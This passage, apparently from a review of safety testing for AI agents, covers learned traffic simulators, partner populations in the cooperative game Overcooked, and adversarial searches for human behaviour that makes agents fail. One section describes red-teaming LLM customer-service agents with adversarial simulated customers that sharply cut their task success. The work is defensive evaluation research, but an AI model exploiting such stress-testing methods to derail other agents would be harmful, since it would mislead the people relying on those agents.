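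Such errors can also produce false crashes. Three of the four learned simulators in that study had a collision in 15 to 16% of scenes, and the fourth in 36%, compared with 5.2% in the recordings. Most of that 5.2% must be measurement error, since real drivers don't crash in one out of every 20 eight-second scenes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues added a second network that makes bad movements less likely, which reduced collisions from 15.7% of scenes to 10.8% but lowered the realism score from 0.765 to 0.719. They argue that the score penalises sensible corrections, which is plausible given the stopped car. But they labelled every collision as an error in the training data, so the second network may also suppress mistakes that a careless human driver would make.

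### More realistic, but more collisions

The self-play study shows how far realism and safety can diverge. Cornelisse and colleagues compared their network with SMART, a next-step predictor trained on the full Waymo training set, about 52 days of driving. In 10,000 new scenes, each model in turn drove one car while all other road users followed their recorded paths.

| Model | Realism score | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
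|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.680 | 2.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| SMART | 0.755 | 1.6% |

SMART was the most realistic by Waymo's score but caused more than twice as many collisions as the self-play network with human data. The difference was larger when each model drove all the cars, with collision rates of 6.1% for SMART and 0.2% for the self-play network. These collisions were simulated, and replayed drivers can't get out of the way, so none of the figures is an estimate of the crash rate on real roads.

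Simulated traffic should include some collisions, because real people do crash, but both models crash far too often. The 10,000 scenes add up to 25 hours of driving. One human driver would be very unlikely to crash in that time, but the self-play network caused about 70 crashes and SMART about 160. If such drivers surrounded an agent under test, some of its collisions would result from the traffic model's mistakes. A developer who chose SMART for its higher realism score would get more of these collisions. The self-play network would cause fewer, but its lower score means that its speeds and distances match people's less well.

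### nuPlan-R

The planner is the part of a driving system that decides where the car goes next. Peng and colleagues tested how much a planner's score depends on the traffic by replacing the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) traffic in nuPlan with a version of Nexus. To save computing time, the learned model drives only the cars most likely to interact with the agent. The simulator chooses these cars by their distance, relative speed and direction. The other cars repeat their recorded movements.

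The researchers first compared the traffic itself in eight-second simulations of difficult scenes.

| Measure | Recorded traffic | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of paths (higher is more varied) | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.987 |
| Mismatch in time to collision (× 100) | – | 6.15 | 1.49 |
| Mismatch in types of path | – | 2.52 | 1.84 |
| Vehicles leaving the road | 4.36% | 0% | 4.79% |
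| Collisions between other vehicles | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.44% |
| Collisions with the agent | 1.53% | 2.33% | 1.45% |

Learned traffic was much closer to the recordings in the variety of its paths and in how close vehicles came to colliding. Replayed cars match the recordings automatically, but this can't explain most of the improvement, since Nexus without the selection step scored 0.975 for diversity and 1.80 for the mismatch in time to collision. The diversity score measures variety in the end points, lengths and curves of paths, not variety among drivers, so identical drivers with different destinations could score well.

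The last row is weaker evidence of realism because an artificial planner drove the agent's car in all these tests. Even the 1.53% is the rate at which that planner collided with cars that couldn't respond, not the rate at which people collide.

Peng and colleagues then tested nine ways of driving the agent's car on two sets of scenes, one random and one hard. The figures are nuPlan scores out of 100, which combine safety, progress, comfort and keeping to speed limits.

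| What drives the agent's car | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| IDM (rules) | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 91.29 | 90.48 | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 56.46 | 59.79 | 42.80 | 46.13 |
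| UrbanDriver (learned) | 60.92 | 66.19 | 49.06 | 55.71 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.64 | 66.28 | 52.44 | 51.12 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |

PDM-Closed uses the IDM to propose several paths near the centre of its lane, simulates each and picks the best, whereas PlanTF imitates human drivers. On the hard set, PDM-Closed led PlanTF by 15 points in IDM traffic but trailed it by 6 in learned traffic. On the random set, PDM-Closed led in both.

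The reversal doesn't show that PlanTF is safer. A planner scores zero in a scene for a major failure, such as a severe collision, leaving the road or making almost no progress. In learned traffic, PDM-Closed avoided a zero in 80.88% of hard scenes and PlanTF in 79.41%. These percentages fit a set of 272 scenes, which would make the difference only four scenes. PlanTF led because its non-zero scores were higher, averaging about 92 points against 83 for PDM-Closed. Comparing crash risk would require separate collision rates.

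### Which traffic is fairer?

Peng and colleagues conclude that learned traffic gives a fairer test, because rule-based planners had benefited from simple traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues had already warned that IDM traffic might favour an IDM planner. In their tests, the IDM planner's score rose from 0.73 among replayed cars to 0.76 among IDM cars, while UrbanDriver's fell from 0.68 to 0.67.

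Learned traffic could have the opposite bias. If the traffic model and a planner learn from the same recordings, the traffic will behave much as the planner predicts, even where both have learned the same errors. Four of the five learned planners scored higher after the change, which could reflect this bias or could mean that they were better all along. RasterModel lost points on both sets, so learning from human driving doesn't guarantee an advantage. The realism tests don't settle the question, because the researchers ran them with a learned planner, Diffusion-Planner, in the agent's car. A rule-based planner may lead the traffic into situations unlike the recordings, where a learned traffic model is less reliable.

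The human driver's score rose by 17 points on the hard set. This is good evidence that IDM traffic created artificial conflicts, but weaker evidence that learned drivers respond as people do. The replayed human can't react, so any traffic that stays close to the recording will suit her, and traffic that copied it exactly would recreate the drive she made.

Those conflicts also show that rule-based traffic doesn't always make an agent look safer than it is. An IDM driver never gets distracted, but in nuPlan it follows the centre of its lane and responds only to what is ahead. Peng and colleagues found that IDM cars forced their way through one junction where learned cars adjusted their paths or gave way. Because IDM drivers are more attentive than real people but less cooperative, testing with them can understate some dangers and overstate others.

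A fairer comparison would train the traffic model on recordings from cities that none of the planners had learned from, then repeat the test with a different kind of traffic model. If PlanTF still led on the hard set, familiarity with the data would be a poor explanation for its lead. Until then, a developer can test a planner in both rule-based and learned traffic and examine the scenes where it crashes in only one, since those show which assumption about the other drivers matters.

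## Testing cooperative agents with populations of partners

A teammate usually depends on the agent under test more than a nearby driver does, because the two share a task and either can spoil the other's work. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with an unfamiliar partner without any practice together. Researchers mostly study it in Overcooked. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that do so. These papers generally measure points rather than harm, so safety testers can borrow their methods more easily than their results.

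### Private conventions

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the research version of the game. Each player occupies a small grid and can step in any of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them. A three-onion soup cooks for 20 time steps and earns the pair 20 points when served. The five standard kitchens include Coordination Ring, where the players share a narrow loop and get in each other's way unless they go round in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the players and neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, one player could do everything, but passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round it.

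Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake lowers the score for both players. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the agent picks an option worth 8 points if its partner also makes the best choice. If the partner doesn't, they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

A partner can also cause trouble without making any mistake. Two copies of an agent that train together may settle on private conventions, habits that work only because both players have them. Agents that trained together in the card game Hanabi used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which a human partner wouldn't guess.

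Cross-play, in which researchers pair agents from separate training runs, is an easy way to detect such conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) trained ten agents by self-play in each kitchen. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the agents averaged 214 points with their own copies but only 96 with each other, although their training runs differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's random starting values.

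### Averaging over partners

The expected return S(c, p) is the average total score when agent c plays with partner p:

S(c, p) = E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the kitchen at step t, aₜ and bₜ are the two players' actions, and R is the number of points they earn. Self-play trains the agent to maximise S(c, c), its score with itself. Population training maximises the average over a partner population, in which partner p has share P(p):

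J(c) = Σ P(p) × S(c, p)

A hypothetical agent that always walks clockwise scores 200 with clockwise partners and zero with counterclockwise ones. A second agent first watches which way its partner goes, which takes time, and scores 180 with anyone. The first agent does better in self-play, by 200 to 180, but with a population split evenly between the two directions it averages only 100, while the second still scores 180.

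J has the same form as the failure rate F, with score in place of failure, but the weights are different. Researchers usually weight all their trained partners equally, whether or not people like them are common. J can therefore be a good training target without being an estimate of how the agent would do with the public.

### How researchers make partners differ

| Method | Source of the differences | Human difference it stands for |
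|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recordings of people playing | Habits and mistakes of the people recorded |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Random seeds and unfinished training | Conventions and skill |
| Maximum Entropy Population | A bonus for varied actions | Habits, without specifying which |
| Hidden-utility Self-Play | Different rewards | Goals and preferences |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | Different kitchens | None directly, but it covers unusual situations that people create |

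Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate players by predicting their next action. They trained two models, each on half the recordings. The first served as the agent's training partner, and the second as a human proxy, which stands in for people during testing. Agents trained with the first model did much better with the proxy than self-play agents did, but the advantage was smaller with real people.

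These models are crude. Some kept walking into each other until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck player move at random. Because a single model learns from all the players, it can also switch between different people's habits from one soup to the next, which no real player would do.

Fictitious Co-Play, described by Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, needs no human data. They trained 32 agents by self-play with different random seeds so that the agents would arrive at different conventions. They saved each agent before training, at half its final score, and at the end of training. The 96 saved versions then served as partners for a new agent. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

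Removing the unfinished versions reduced deliveries from 10.6 to 4.7 per game with a human proxy, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. A study with 114 people confirmed that including the unfinished versions helped. They are still an odd model of a beginner, since an untrained network presses buttons at random, while a human beginner may stand still to work out the recipe. Strouse and colleagues found that people spent little of the game moving.

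In Maximum Entropy Population, partners earn the game's points plus a bonus, α × H(p̄). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines p̄ as the average of all the partners' action probabilities in the current situation. H is entropy, which is zero if only one action is possible and grows as the probabilities even out. If one partner always goes left in some situation and another always goes right, the average is half and half, and H is ln 2, or about 0.69. But two partners who each toss a coin to choose between left and right earn the same bonus, even though their habits don't differ.

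Zhang and colleagues use a measure that separates the two cases, the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D = H(p̄) − average of H(pⱼ)

Here pⱼ denotes partner j's own action probabilities. In the example, D is 0.69 for the two consistent partners and zero for the coin-tossers. A population with a high D can still contain near-duplicates. The Maximum Entropy population for Forced Coordination had a D of 0.200, but its two most similar partners differed by only 0.005, so they represent the same kind of person.

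Hidden-utility Self-Play gives each partner its own reward, which the agent can't see. One partner may earn points for standing still, while another loses points for picking up dishes. According to *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, a suitable hidden reward can produce any human behaviour that is consistent and doesn't adapt to the partner. This leaves out a lot of human behaviour, since people do adapt. Researchers also have to choose which events to reward, so the partners won't show preferences the researchers didn't think of.

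Cross-Environment Cooperation returns to self-play but trains agents in constantly changing kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that these agents cooperate with new partners, including people, in kitchens they have never seen. The idea is that a memorised routine won't work when the pots keep moving, so the agent has to learn more general ways of cooperating.

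Kang and colleagues combine some of these ideas by varying the kitchen only for the partners. A partner loses points for getting close to a certain state, such as standing in a particular spot, so it has to find another way to do the job. The resulting partners take unusual routes but are still competent, unlike partners that are erratic because they act at random. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, agents trained with these partners scored 316 when paired with agents from other training runs, compared with 166 for agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play.

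### Partners who change during a game

A partner drawn from any of these populations normally keeps the same habits throughout a game, but a person may change theirs partway through. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how an agent handles such a change by replacing its partner mid-game with one that behaved differently.

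Their agent first learns partner types from recorded games between AI players, by grouping similar styles of play. During a game, it keeps a weight for each type and raises the weights of those that predict the partner's actions well. It then mixes the weights slightly:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α/K

With five types (K = 5) and an α of 0.05, no weight can fall below 1%, so the agent can recover quickly if the partner changes style. A version without this step put so much weight on the first partner's type that it never adjusted to the second, and its score dropped in the second half. In a study with 119 people, the full version scored higher than two other agents.

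An abrupt switch is a harsh test of adaptation and is easy to add to any partner population. It doesn't cover slow changes, such as a player getting tired or learning what the agent does.

### Cross-Environment Co-Play

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, varies both the partners and the kitchens. They first trained agents by self-play in constantly changing kitchens. They then took six of these agents, each at an early, middle and late stage of training, and used the resulting 18 versions as partners for a new agent, again in changing kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some ability to predict the partner's actions.

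The researchers compared the method with earlier ones in three tests:

- **Unfamiliar agents:** they paired agents from separate runs of the same method, in the five standard kitchens and 100 new ones.
- **Human proxies:** they cloned players from Carroll and colleagues' recordings, using separate recordings for the proxies in the test.
- **People:** 73 people each played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, one game of 200 steps with each of six agents, in random order.

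Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average score in all three, and its lead with human partners was statistically significant. The participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents. The result is more impressive because this agent had never trained in the five standard kitchens, while the fixed-kitchen methods had trained separately in each.

The three tests therefore agree on the winner. If each had ranked six agents at random, that would have happened only one time in 36, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But the tests may still disagree on second to sixth place, which matters to a tester choosing between weaker agents. The first test is also a poor basis for ranking because each method is tested with different partners. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play plays with others trained the same way, so its score depends partly on how easy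 those partners are to work with.

Partner variety doesn't fully explain the new method's success. Averaged over the kitchens, D was 0.299 for its partners and 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play's. CoMeDi, the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, had the highest D, 0.429, but did worse with people than the new method. Varying the kitchens wasn't enough either. In a simpler game, where two players must meet at one of two goals, agents trained only on varied environments scored about half as much as the new method's agents when both the partner and the goals were unfamiliar.

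The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, one pot held two onions and another held one. With a well-trained partner, the agent put its onion in the second pot, which the partner could help fill. With a poorly trained partner, it more often completed the first pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. A tester who used only skilled partners would miss this adjustment.

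### When people change the ranking

Results with simulated partners don't always predict which agent will do best with people. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that uses its last five games with a partner to decide how to play the next one. They compared it with three other agents in Coordination Ring, first with ten simulated partners and then with 36 people.

| Agent | Average score with simulated partners | Average score with people |
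|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility Self-Play | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 | 51.0 |

Hidden-utility Self-Play went from first place in simulation to last. Its first place means little, because the top three agents were too close to separate. But in simulation it was well ahead of behaviour cloning, which here imitated agents rather than people, and it then fell about 10 points behind. A tester who had used the simulation to drop the weakest agent would have kept Hidden-utility Self-Play and dropped a better agent.

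The simulated partners had hidden preferences, like the partners the Hidden-utility agent had trained with, which may have inflated that agent's score. This can't be the full explanation, because CooT had learned from the same population and did best with people. CooT's memory may have helped more with people, who played eight rounds in a row with each agent and could also adapt to it.

### Unfamiliar people or unfamiliar situations?

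Gessler and colleagues question whether Overcooked tests coordination at all. They illustrate the problem with a guessing game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button lights one of its two numbered bulbs, and whether that bulb's number is odd or even tells Bob which animal Alice saw. Bob could always guess correctly, whichever button Alice chose. But if he has trained with an Alice who always presses the same button, he fails with an Alice who presses another, because he has never seen that button's bulbs, not because their conventions conflict.

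To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked is of this kind, the researchers let agents from separate runs play together and saved every tenth state of the game. They then trained each agent by self-play alone, as before, but started its games from these saved states.

| Kitchen | With copies | With strangers | With copies, varied starts | With strangers, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
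| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states, rather than conflicting conventions, cause most of the failures. The table supports this strongly for Forced Coordination, where the gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers nearly disappeared. In Coordination Ring, the score with strangers doubled, but the score with copies also rose, and 60% of the gap remained. Across the three difficult kitchens combined, the gap shrank by a little more than half. All the pairs were AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gap would shrink with human partners.

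The two explanations also overlap, because unfamiliar partners create unfamiliar states. A person who leaves plates on several counters may confuse the agent only through how the kitchen looks afterwards, not through how she moves. A tester can separate the two causes by starting a game from the messy kitchen and giving the agent a copy of itself as partner. If the agent still fails, the developer should train it in more varied situations, but if it copes, the person's behaviour is the more likely cause.

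In their new version of the game, Gessler and colleagues made coordination harder to avoid. Players see only part of the kitchen, and sometimes only one of them can see which soup to make. In one of these kitchens, agents scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with strangers, and varying the starting states raised the score with strangers only to −17. Self-play agents had learned to signal the recipe by, for instance, placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With strangers, some stalled and others kept delivering the wrong soup. This difference matters for safety testing because an agent that acts on a misread signal can do more damage than one that stops.

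### A good score without cooperation

A team can also score well while its members hardly cooperate. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted how often one player's action made the other's possible, for example when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They called such an interaction constructive if the item ended up in a served soup and the players hadn't just passed it back and forth.

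The final sample of 31 people played with four agents, including ones trained by Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population and Hidden-utility Self-Play. The correlation between score and constructive cooperation was 0.81 in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where neither player can succeed alone, and 0.19 in the Counter Circuit kitchen, where cooperation is optional. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in score that cooperation accounted for, which was about 66% in Forced Coordination and 4% in Counter Circuit.

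In Counter Circuit, the agents ignored 70 to 98% of people's attempts to cooperate. The true figures may be lower, because the researchers counted any action that the agent could have built on as an attempt, and someone who puts an onion on the counter may only want to free her hands. A scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook gives clearer evidence. The agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and Hidden-utility Self-Play never used these onions, and their teams scored zero.

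A capable person can hide an agent's weakness by doing its work herself. The score would look fine until she was too busy to do both jobs or a task required both of them. Testers can detect this weakness by including partners who do only half the job, or by measuring how much the score falls when the person does less.

### Using partner populations in a safety test

The score experiments give good evidence that an agent's success with familiar partners is a poor guide to its success with strangers, but they can't show which agent is safer. An agent that freezes when it meets an unfamiliar partner scores low, but freezing is harmless in some jobs and dangerous in others, such as driving on a motorway. A high-scoring agent may get its points by pushing past people.

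Kang and colleagues came closer to measuring harm. In their study, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, and the researchers counted how often the human and the agent blocked each other's movement, per soup delivered. Their own method had the fewest collisions per delivery. But this figure falls when a team delivers more soups, even if the number of collisions stays the same. If two agents each collide with a person 12 times in a game, and one team delivers six soups while the other delivers three, the rates are two and four collisions per delivery. A safety tester should also report collisions per minute.

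The simplest way to adapt a partner population is to keep the partners and replace R with a measure of harm. S(c, p) then gives the expected harm with each partner. For many artificial partners, nobody knows how common similar people are, so the tester should report results for each partner or type rather than averaging them into a rate for real users.

The partners should also come from methods that the developer didn't use for training. When Kang and colleagues paired agents with partners from other methods, agents trained with most of the earlier methods scored substantially lower than they did with partners from their own method. Even a varied population is unlikely to include every dangerous habit, so it doesn't replace tests for particular difficult partners, such as the tests Knott and colleagues wrote.

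Finally, the tester has to tell a bad agent from a difficult partner. Wang and colleagues divide the agent's score with each partner by the best score of any agent they trained for that partner. An agent that gets 30 points with a partner who refuses to carry dishes may be doing well if the best possible result is 35. They left out partners with whom even the best agent scored zero, since the ratio is then undefined. A safety test should include those partners, because an agent can still harm someone who has collapsed or walked away, or fail to call for help, even if she can't help make soup.

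## Searching for human behaviour that makes an agent fail

However varied a partner population is, it contains only the kinds of people its designers thought of or training happened to produce. Even if it includes people who make the agent fail, they may be so rare that a random sample misses them. By the rule of three, a tester who samples at random needs about 300,000 encounters without a failure to be confident that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000.

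Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed that a large test can easily miss a real weakness. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, over about 300,000 attempts. The finished agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so a random test would have needed more attempts than the training did to have a 95% chance of producing a fall. When they ran random tests on 50 versions of the agent, 36 never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

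Testers can instead search for failures deliberately. Uesato and colleagues used falls by earlier, clumsier versions of an agent to train a network to predict which starting postures were dangerous. Testing the postures it rated most dangerous typically produced a fall after 33 attempts instead of 110,000. A similar search in a driving game found a crash after 5 attempts instead of 1,000. The method works only if earlier versions fail in similar ways to the finished one. Neither experiment included people; the searches varied only the starting posture and the shape of the track. A tester who searches over human behaviour also has to decide what a person could plausibly do.

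### Writing difficult partners by hand

Knott and colleagues borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers write down unusual inputs and the correct output for each. They listed unusual situations in an Overcooked kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter, and unusual partners, such as a beginner or someone who has stopped playing. They kept a situation only if the right response would be obvious to a person. To find more, they watched trained agents play and then played with them in deliberately odd ways. The final set has ten kinds of test.

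| What is unusual | Kinds of test | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kitchen | 5 | The agent is holding an object it can't use | Put it on a counter |
| The partner | 3 | The partner is blocking the supply of something the agent needs | Take one from a counter instead |
| The partner, as shown by earlier behaviour | 2 | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's jobs |

An agent passes if it gives the right response within a time limit. Small details, such as where a chef starts, can change what a trained agent does, so each test has several versions. The score is the average success rate over 50 runs.

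To check that the tests could be passed, the researchers tried a hand-written planner, which lists the jobs to be done and picks one. They also tried a version of the planner fitted to recorded human games and a network trained to imitate the people in those games.

| Player | Average game score | Kitchen tests | Partner tests | Partner tests with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 71.8 | 21% | 45% | 29% |
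| Planner fitted to people | 77.7 | 81% | 74% | 53% |
| Planner at full ability | – | 86% | 95% | 75% |

The first two players had similar game scores, but the imitator failed most of the kitchen tests. It had learned from ordinary games, so it had little to imitate when the kitchen was in an unusual state. The planner has essentially no memory, yet it passed 75% of the memory tests (last column). This is a weakness in the tests, because an agent can often pass them without working out what kind of partner it has.

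The tests also led to different conclusions about training methods than the average game score did. When Knott and colleagues started training games from situations that had come up between human players, test results improved in nearly every category. The average game score stayed the same for agents trained with imitators and fell for those trained with planners, so a developer who looked only at that score would have rejected the change. When they trained agents with a mixture of imitators and planners instead of imitators alone, the game score rose a lot but the test results hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the score rose because the partners used to measure it were the same kind of mixture.

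Most of these tests check whether the agent does something useful, not whether it does harm. *HRIBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm by including a human "intruder" who disrupts a robot's work. The robots often carried on with their original plan and came unsafely close to the person. Hand-written tests can only include behaviour that somebody has thought of, so researchers have also tried to automate the search.

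### The natural-adversarial frontier

A program that can choose a partner's every move finds failures too easily. Knott and colleagues point out that in Overcooked the partner could just stand at the serving counter, and no agent would ever score. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, therefore penalised unnatural behaviour in the search. In their task, a robot arm scratches an itch on a seated person's arm, and only the person knows where the itch is. The robot gains reward for scratching the right place and loses reward for touching the person anywhere else.

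The method, called RIGID, keeps the robot fixed and trains a simulated person to maximise

−R − λ × D

Here R is the robot's reward and D measures how far the person's motion departs from a set of reference motions. A second network, the discriminator, estimates D by learning to distinguish the person's motion from the reference motions. The person does whatever harms the robot's performance most if λ is zero, but moves as in the reference set if λ is very large, and the robot then does well. He and colleagues trained 54 simulated people with different values of λ and plotted how natural each one was against how badly the robot did. The outer edge of these points, the natural-adversarial frontier, shows the worst result found at each level of naturalness. A smaller area under it means a more robust robot.

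The robots succeeded almost every time with the simulated person they had trained with. But they failed many times when the person's motion had a naturalness score between 0.4 and 0.8, meaning that the discriminator classified roughly 40 to 80% of the motion as belonging to the reference set. In some of the illustrated failures, the robot hit the person's head.

"Natural" here means natural for a simulated person. The reference set was 40 recordings, totalling about ten minutes, of a simulated person who had learned to move by training with a robot. The discriminator also scored each moment separately, so ordinary poses in a strange order could still count as natural. Fifteen people compared RIGID's motions with real users' motions that had similar naturalness scores, and saw no large difference. But they judged how closely each motion resembled the simulated person's, not whether anyone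 would really move that way.

He and colleagues also had eight beginners use two of the robots in virtual reality, and one of the researchers tried to make the robots fail. None of their motions was both more natural and more damaging than those on the frontier. The researchers take this as evidence that the frontier covers the failures people would cause. Eight users are too few to show that. Even if 30% of people would cause failures beyond the frontier, there would be a 6% chance that none of the eight did. The researcher's attempts are better evidence that the failures matter. The researcher could send one robot into an unstable spin just by extending an arm, which any patient might do.

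The frontier can also show whether a remedy works. Ordinary training gave an area of 0.630. Training with three different simulated people reduced it to 0.584, but the robot's success rate fell from 100% to 83%. PALM, a method that trains with a wider range of human behaviour, gave 0.668. This is worse than ordinary training, although the paper's text describes it as an improvement. Small differences may be due to chance, because two robots that differed only in their random seed also had different areas. Retraining on failures from the frontier gave the best result, 0.473, with a success rate of 100%. But that robot had practised against the same kind of adversary used to test it, so the result may overstate how much safer it would be with people.

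### Adversaries limited to cooperative play

Another way to keep an adversary realistic is to let it choose only from partners that a generative model can produce. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on 100,000 Overcooked games between AI agents turns a list of 16 numbers into a partner with a particular style of play. The researchers froze this model and trained an adversary to choose the numbers. The adversary could pick an awkward style but could not change the model to produce new kinds of sabotage.

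The adversary's goal also matters. If it simply minimises the team's score, it looks for useless partners. Chaudhary and colleagues instead had it maximise regret:

regret = S(p, p) − S(c, p)

Suppose a partner who passes onions over the counter scores 200 with a copy of itself but only 60 with the agent. The regret is the difference, 140, so the adversary keeps choosing such partners until the agent learns to work with them. A partner who never moves scores zero with its own copy, so its regret can't be above zero and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. When the researchers tried minimising the score instead, the adversary settled on partners such as one who stood in a corner. The frozen model could therefore produce partners who don't cooperate at all, even though it had learned only from cooperative games.

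Forty people then played six rounds each, every round with a different agent. In a kitchen where players can make soup from onions or tomatoes, the new agent scored 38% higher than the best earlier method. In Counter Circuit, it was not significantly better than the two strongest alternatives. The 38% is probably less certain than it appears from the statistics. One comparison has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hardly possible with one score from each of 40 people, so the analysis may have treated many measurements from the same person as independent.

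The study measured game scores and used the adversary for training, but a tester could run the same search against a finished agent and measure harm instead of score. Regret would then need a different definition, because a partner who stands still is useless for teaching teamwork but could, in a hospital or a car, be someone who has fainted. The tester could compare the harm the agent does with the least harm any agent could do with the same partner. The search would then include people who can't help and leave out only harm that no agent could prevent.

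### Would a person really do that?

The main objection to these searches is that an adversary may find failures that no person would cause. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that real road users don't try to crash, so simulated ones that do may move unnaturally. A developer who fixes these unrealistic failures may waste effort, or make the agent worse with ordinary people.

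Researchers usually respond by limiting the adversary to plausible behaviour. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a traffic model that gives a probability to each of 3,969 possible movements. Every half second, the adversarial driver picks from the 20 most probable movements the one that brings it closest to the car under test, excluding any that would make a crash unavoidable. If the car then crashes, a better driving system could probably have prevented the crash.

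This limit rules out absurd single movements but not improbable sequences. Suppose each movement the adversary picks is five times less likely than the one a typical driver would make. Over eight seconds, or 16 movements, the sequence becomes 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, times less likely than a typical driver's. The limit can also exclude rare human behaviour such as sudden swerves, as similar limits do in learned traffic.

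Limits on simulated customers can exclude behaviour that real customers show. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, search for instructions that make a simulated customer difficult without changing what the customer wants. A language model rewrites the instructions after each round of conversations, and an automatic score based on the agent's failures determines which versions are kept. Another language model rejects conversations in which the customer sounds unnatural, contradicts themselves, repeats themselves too much or never gives the necessary information. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of two people who checked 100 conversations. But real customers do all of these things, and an agent may cancel the wrong order because a confused customer contradicted herself.

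Even with these limits, the search found serious weaknesses. On tau-bench's shopping tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate fell from 58.8% with an ordinary simulated customer to 38.4% with the behaviour the search found, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 48.0% to 33.2%. The paper's headline figures of 69% and 62% are larger because they measure the fall in the chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. That chance drops faster than the single-attempt success rate. If attempts are independent, a fall from 80% to 70% in single attempts cuts it from 41% to 24%. All these figures measure task success, not harm.

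Difficult customers found with two other models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore need to repeat the search for each new agent instead of relying on a fixed collection of such customers.

The objection is a good reason not to treat every failure as a likely accident, but a weaker reason to ignore failures. Ordinary behaviour could trigger the fault in the robot that spun when someone extended an arm. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that strict limits to keep behaviour realistic can make a search less effective. It is therefore better to search under several limits, as He and colleagues do, and then check whether people behave in the ways that caused the failures.

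### Why a search gives no failure rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the third gives a failure rate, and it requires knowing how likely each human behaviour is and accounting for all the ways the agent can fail.

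The number of attempts a search needs to make an agent fail doesn't show how often the agent would fail with real users. A search might need 20 attempts for an agent that fails when people change their minds halfway through, which 1 in 100 users do, and also 20 for an agent that fails only with an odd sequence of requests that 1 in a million users would make. The first agent could fail 10,000 times as often. The share of attempts that fail doesn't measure this either, because it rises as the search gets better. Searches also tend to converge on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out, so an agent with one weakness can look as bad as an agent with ten. If a search finds no failures, the agent may still have some that a better search would find.

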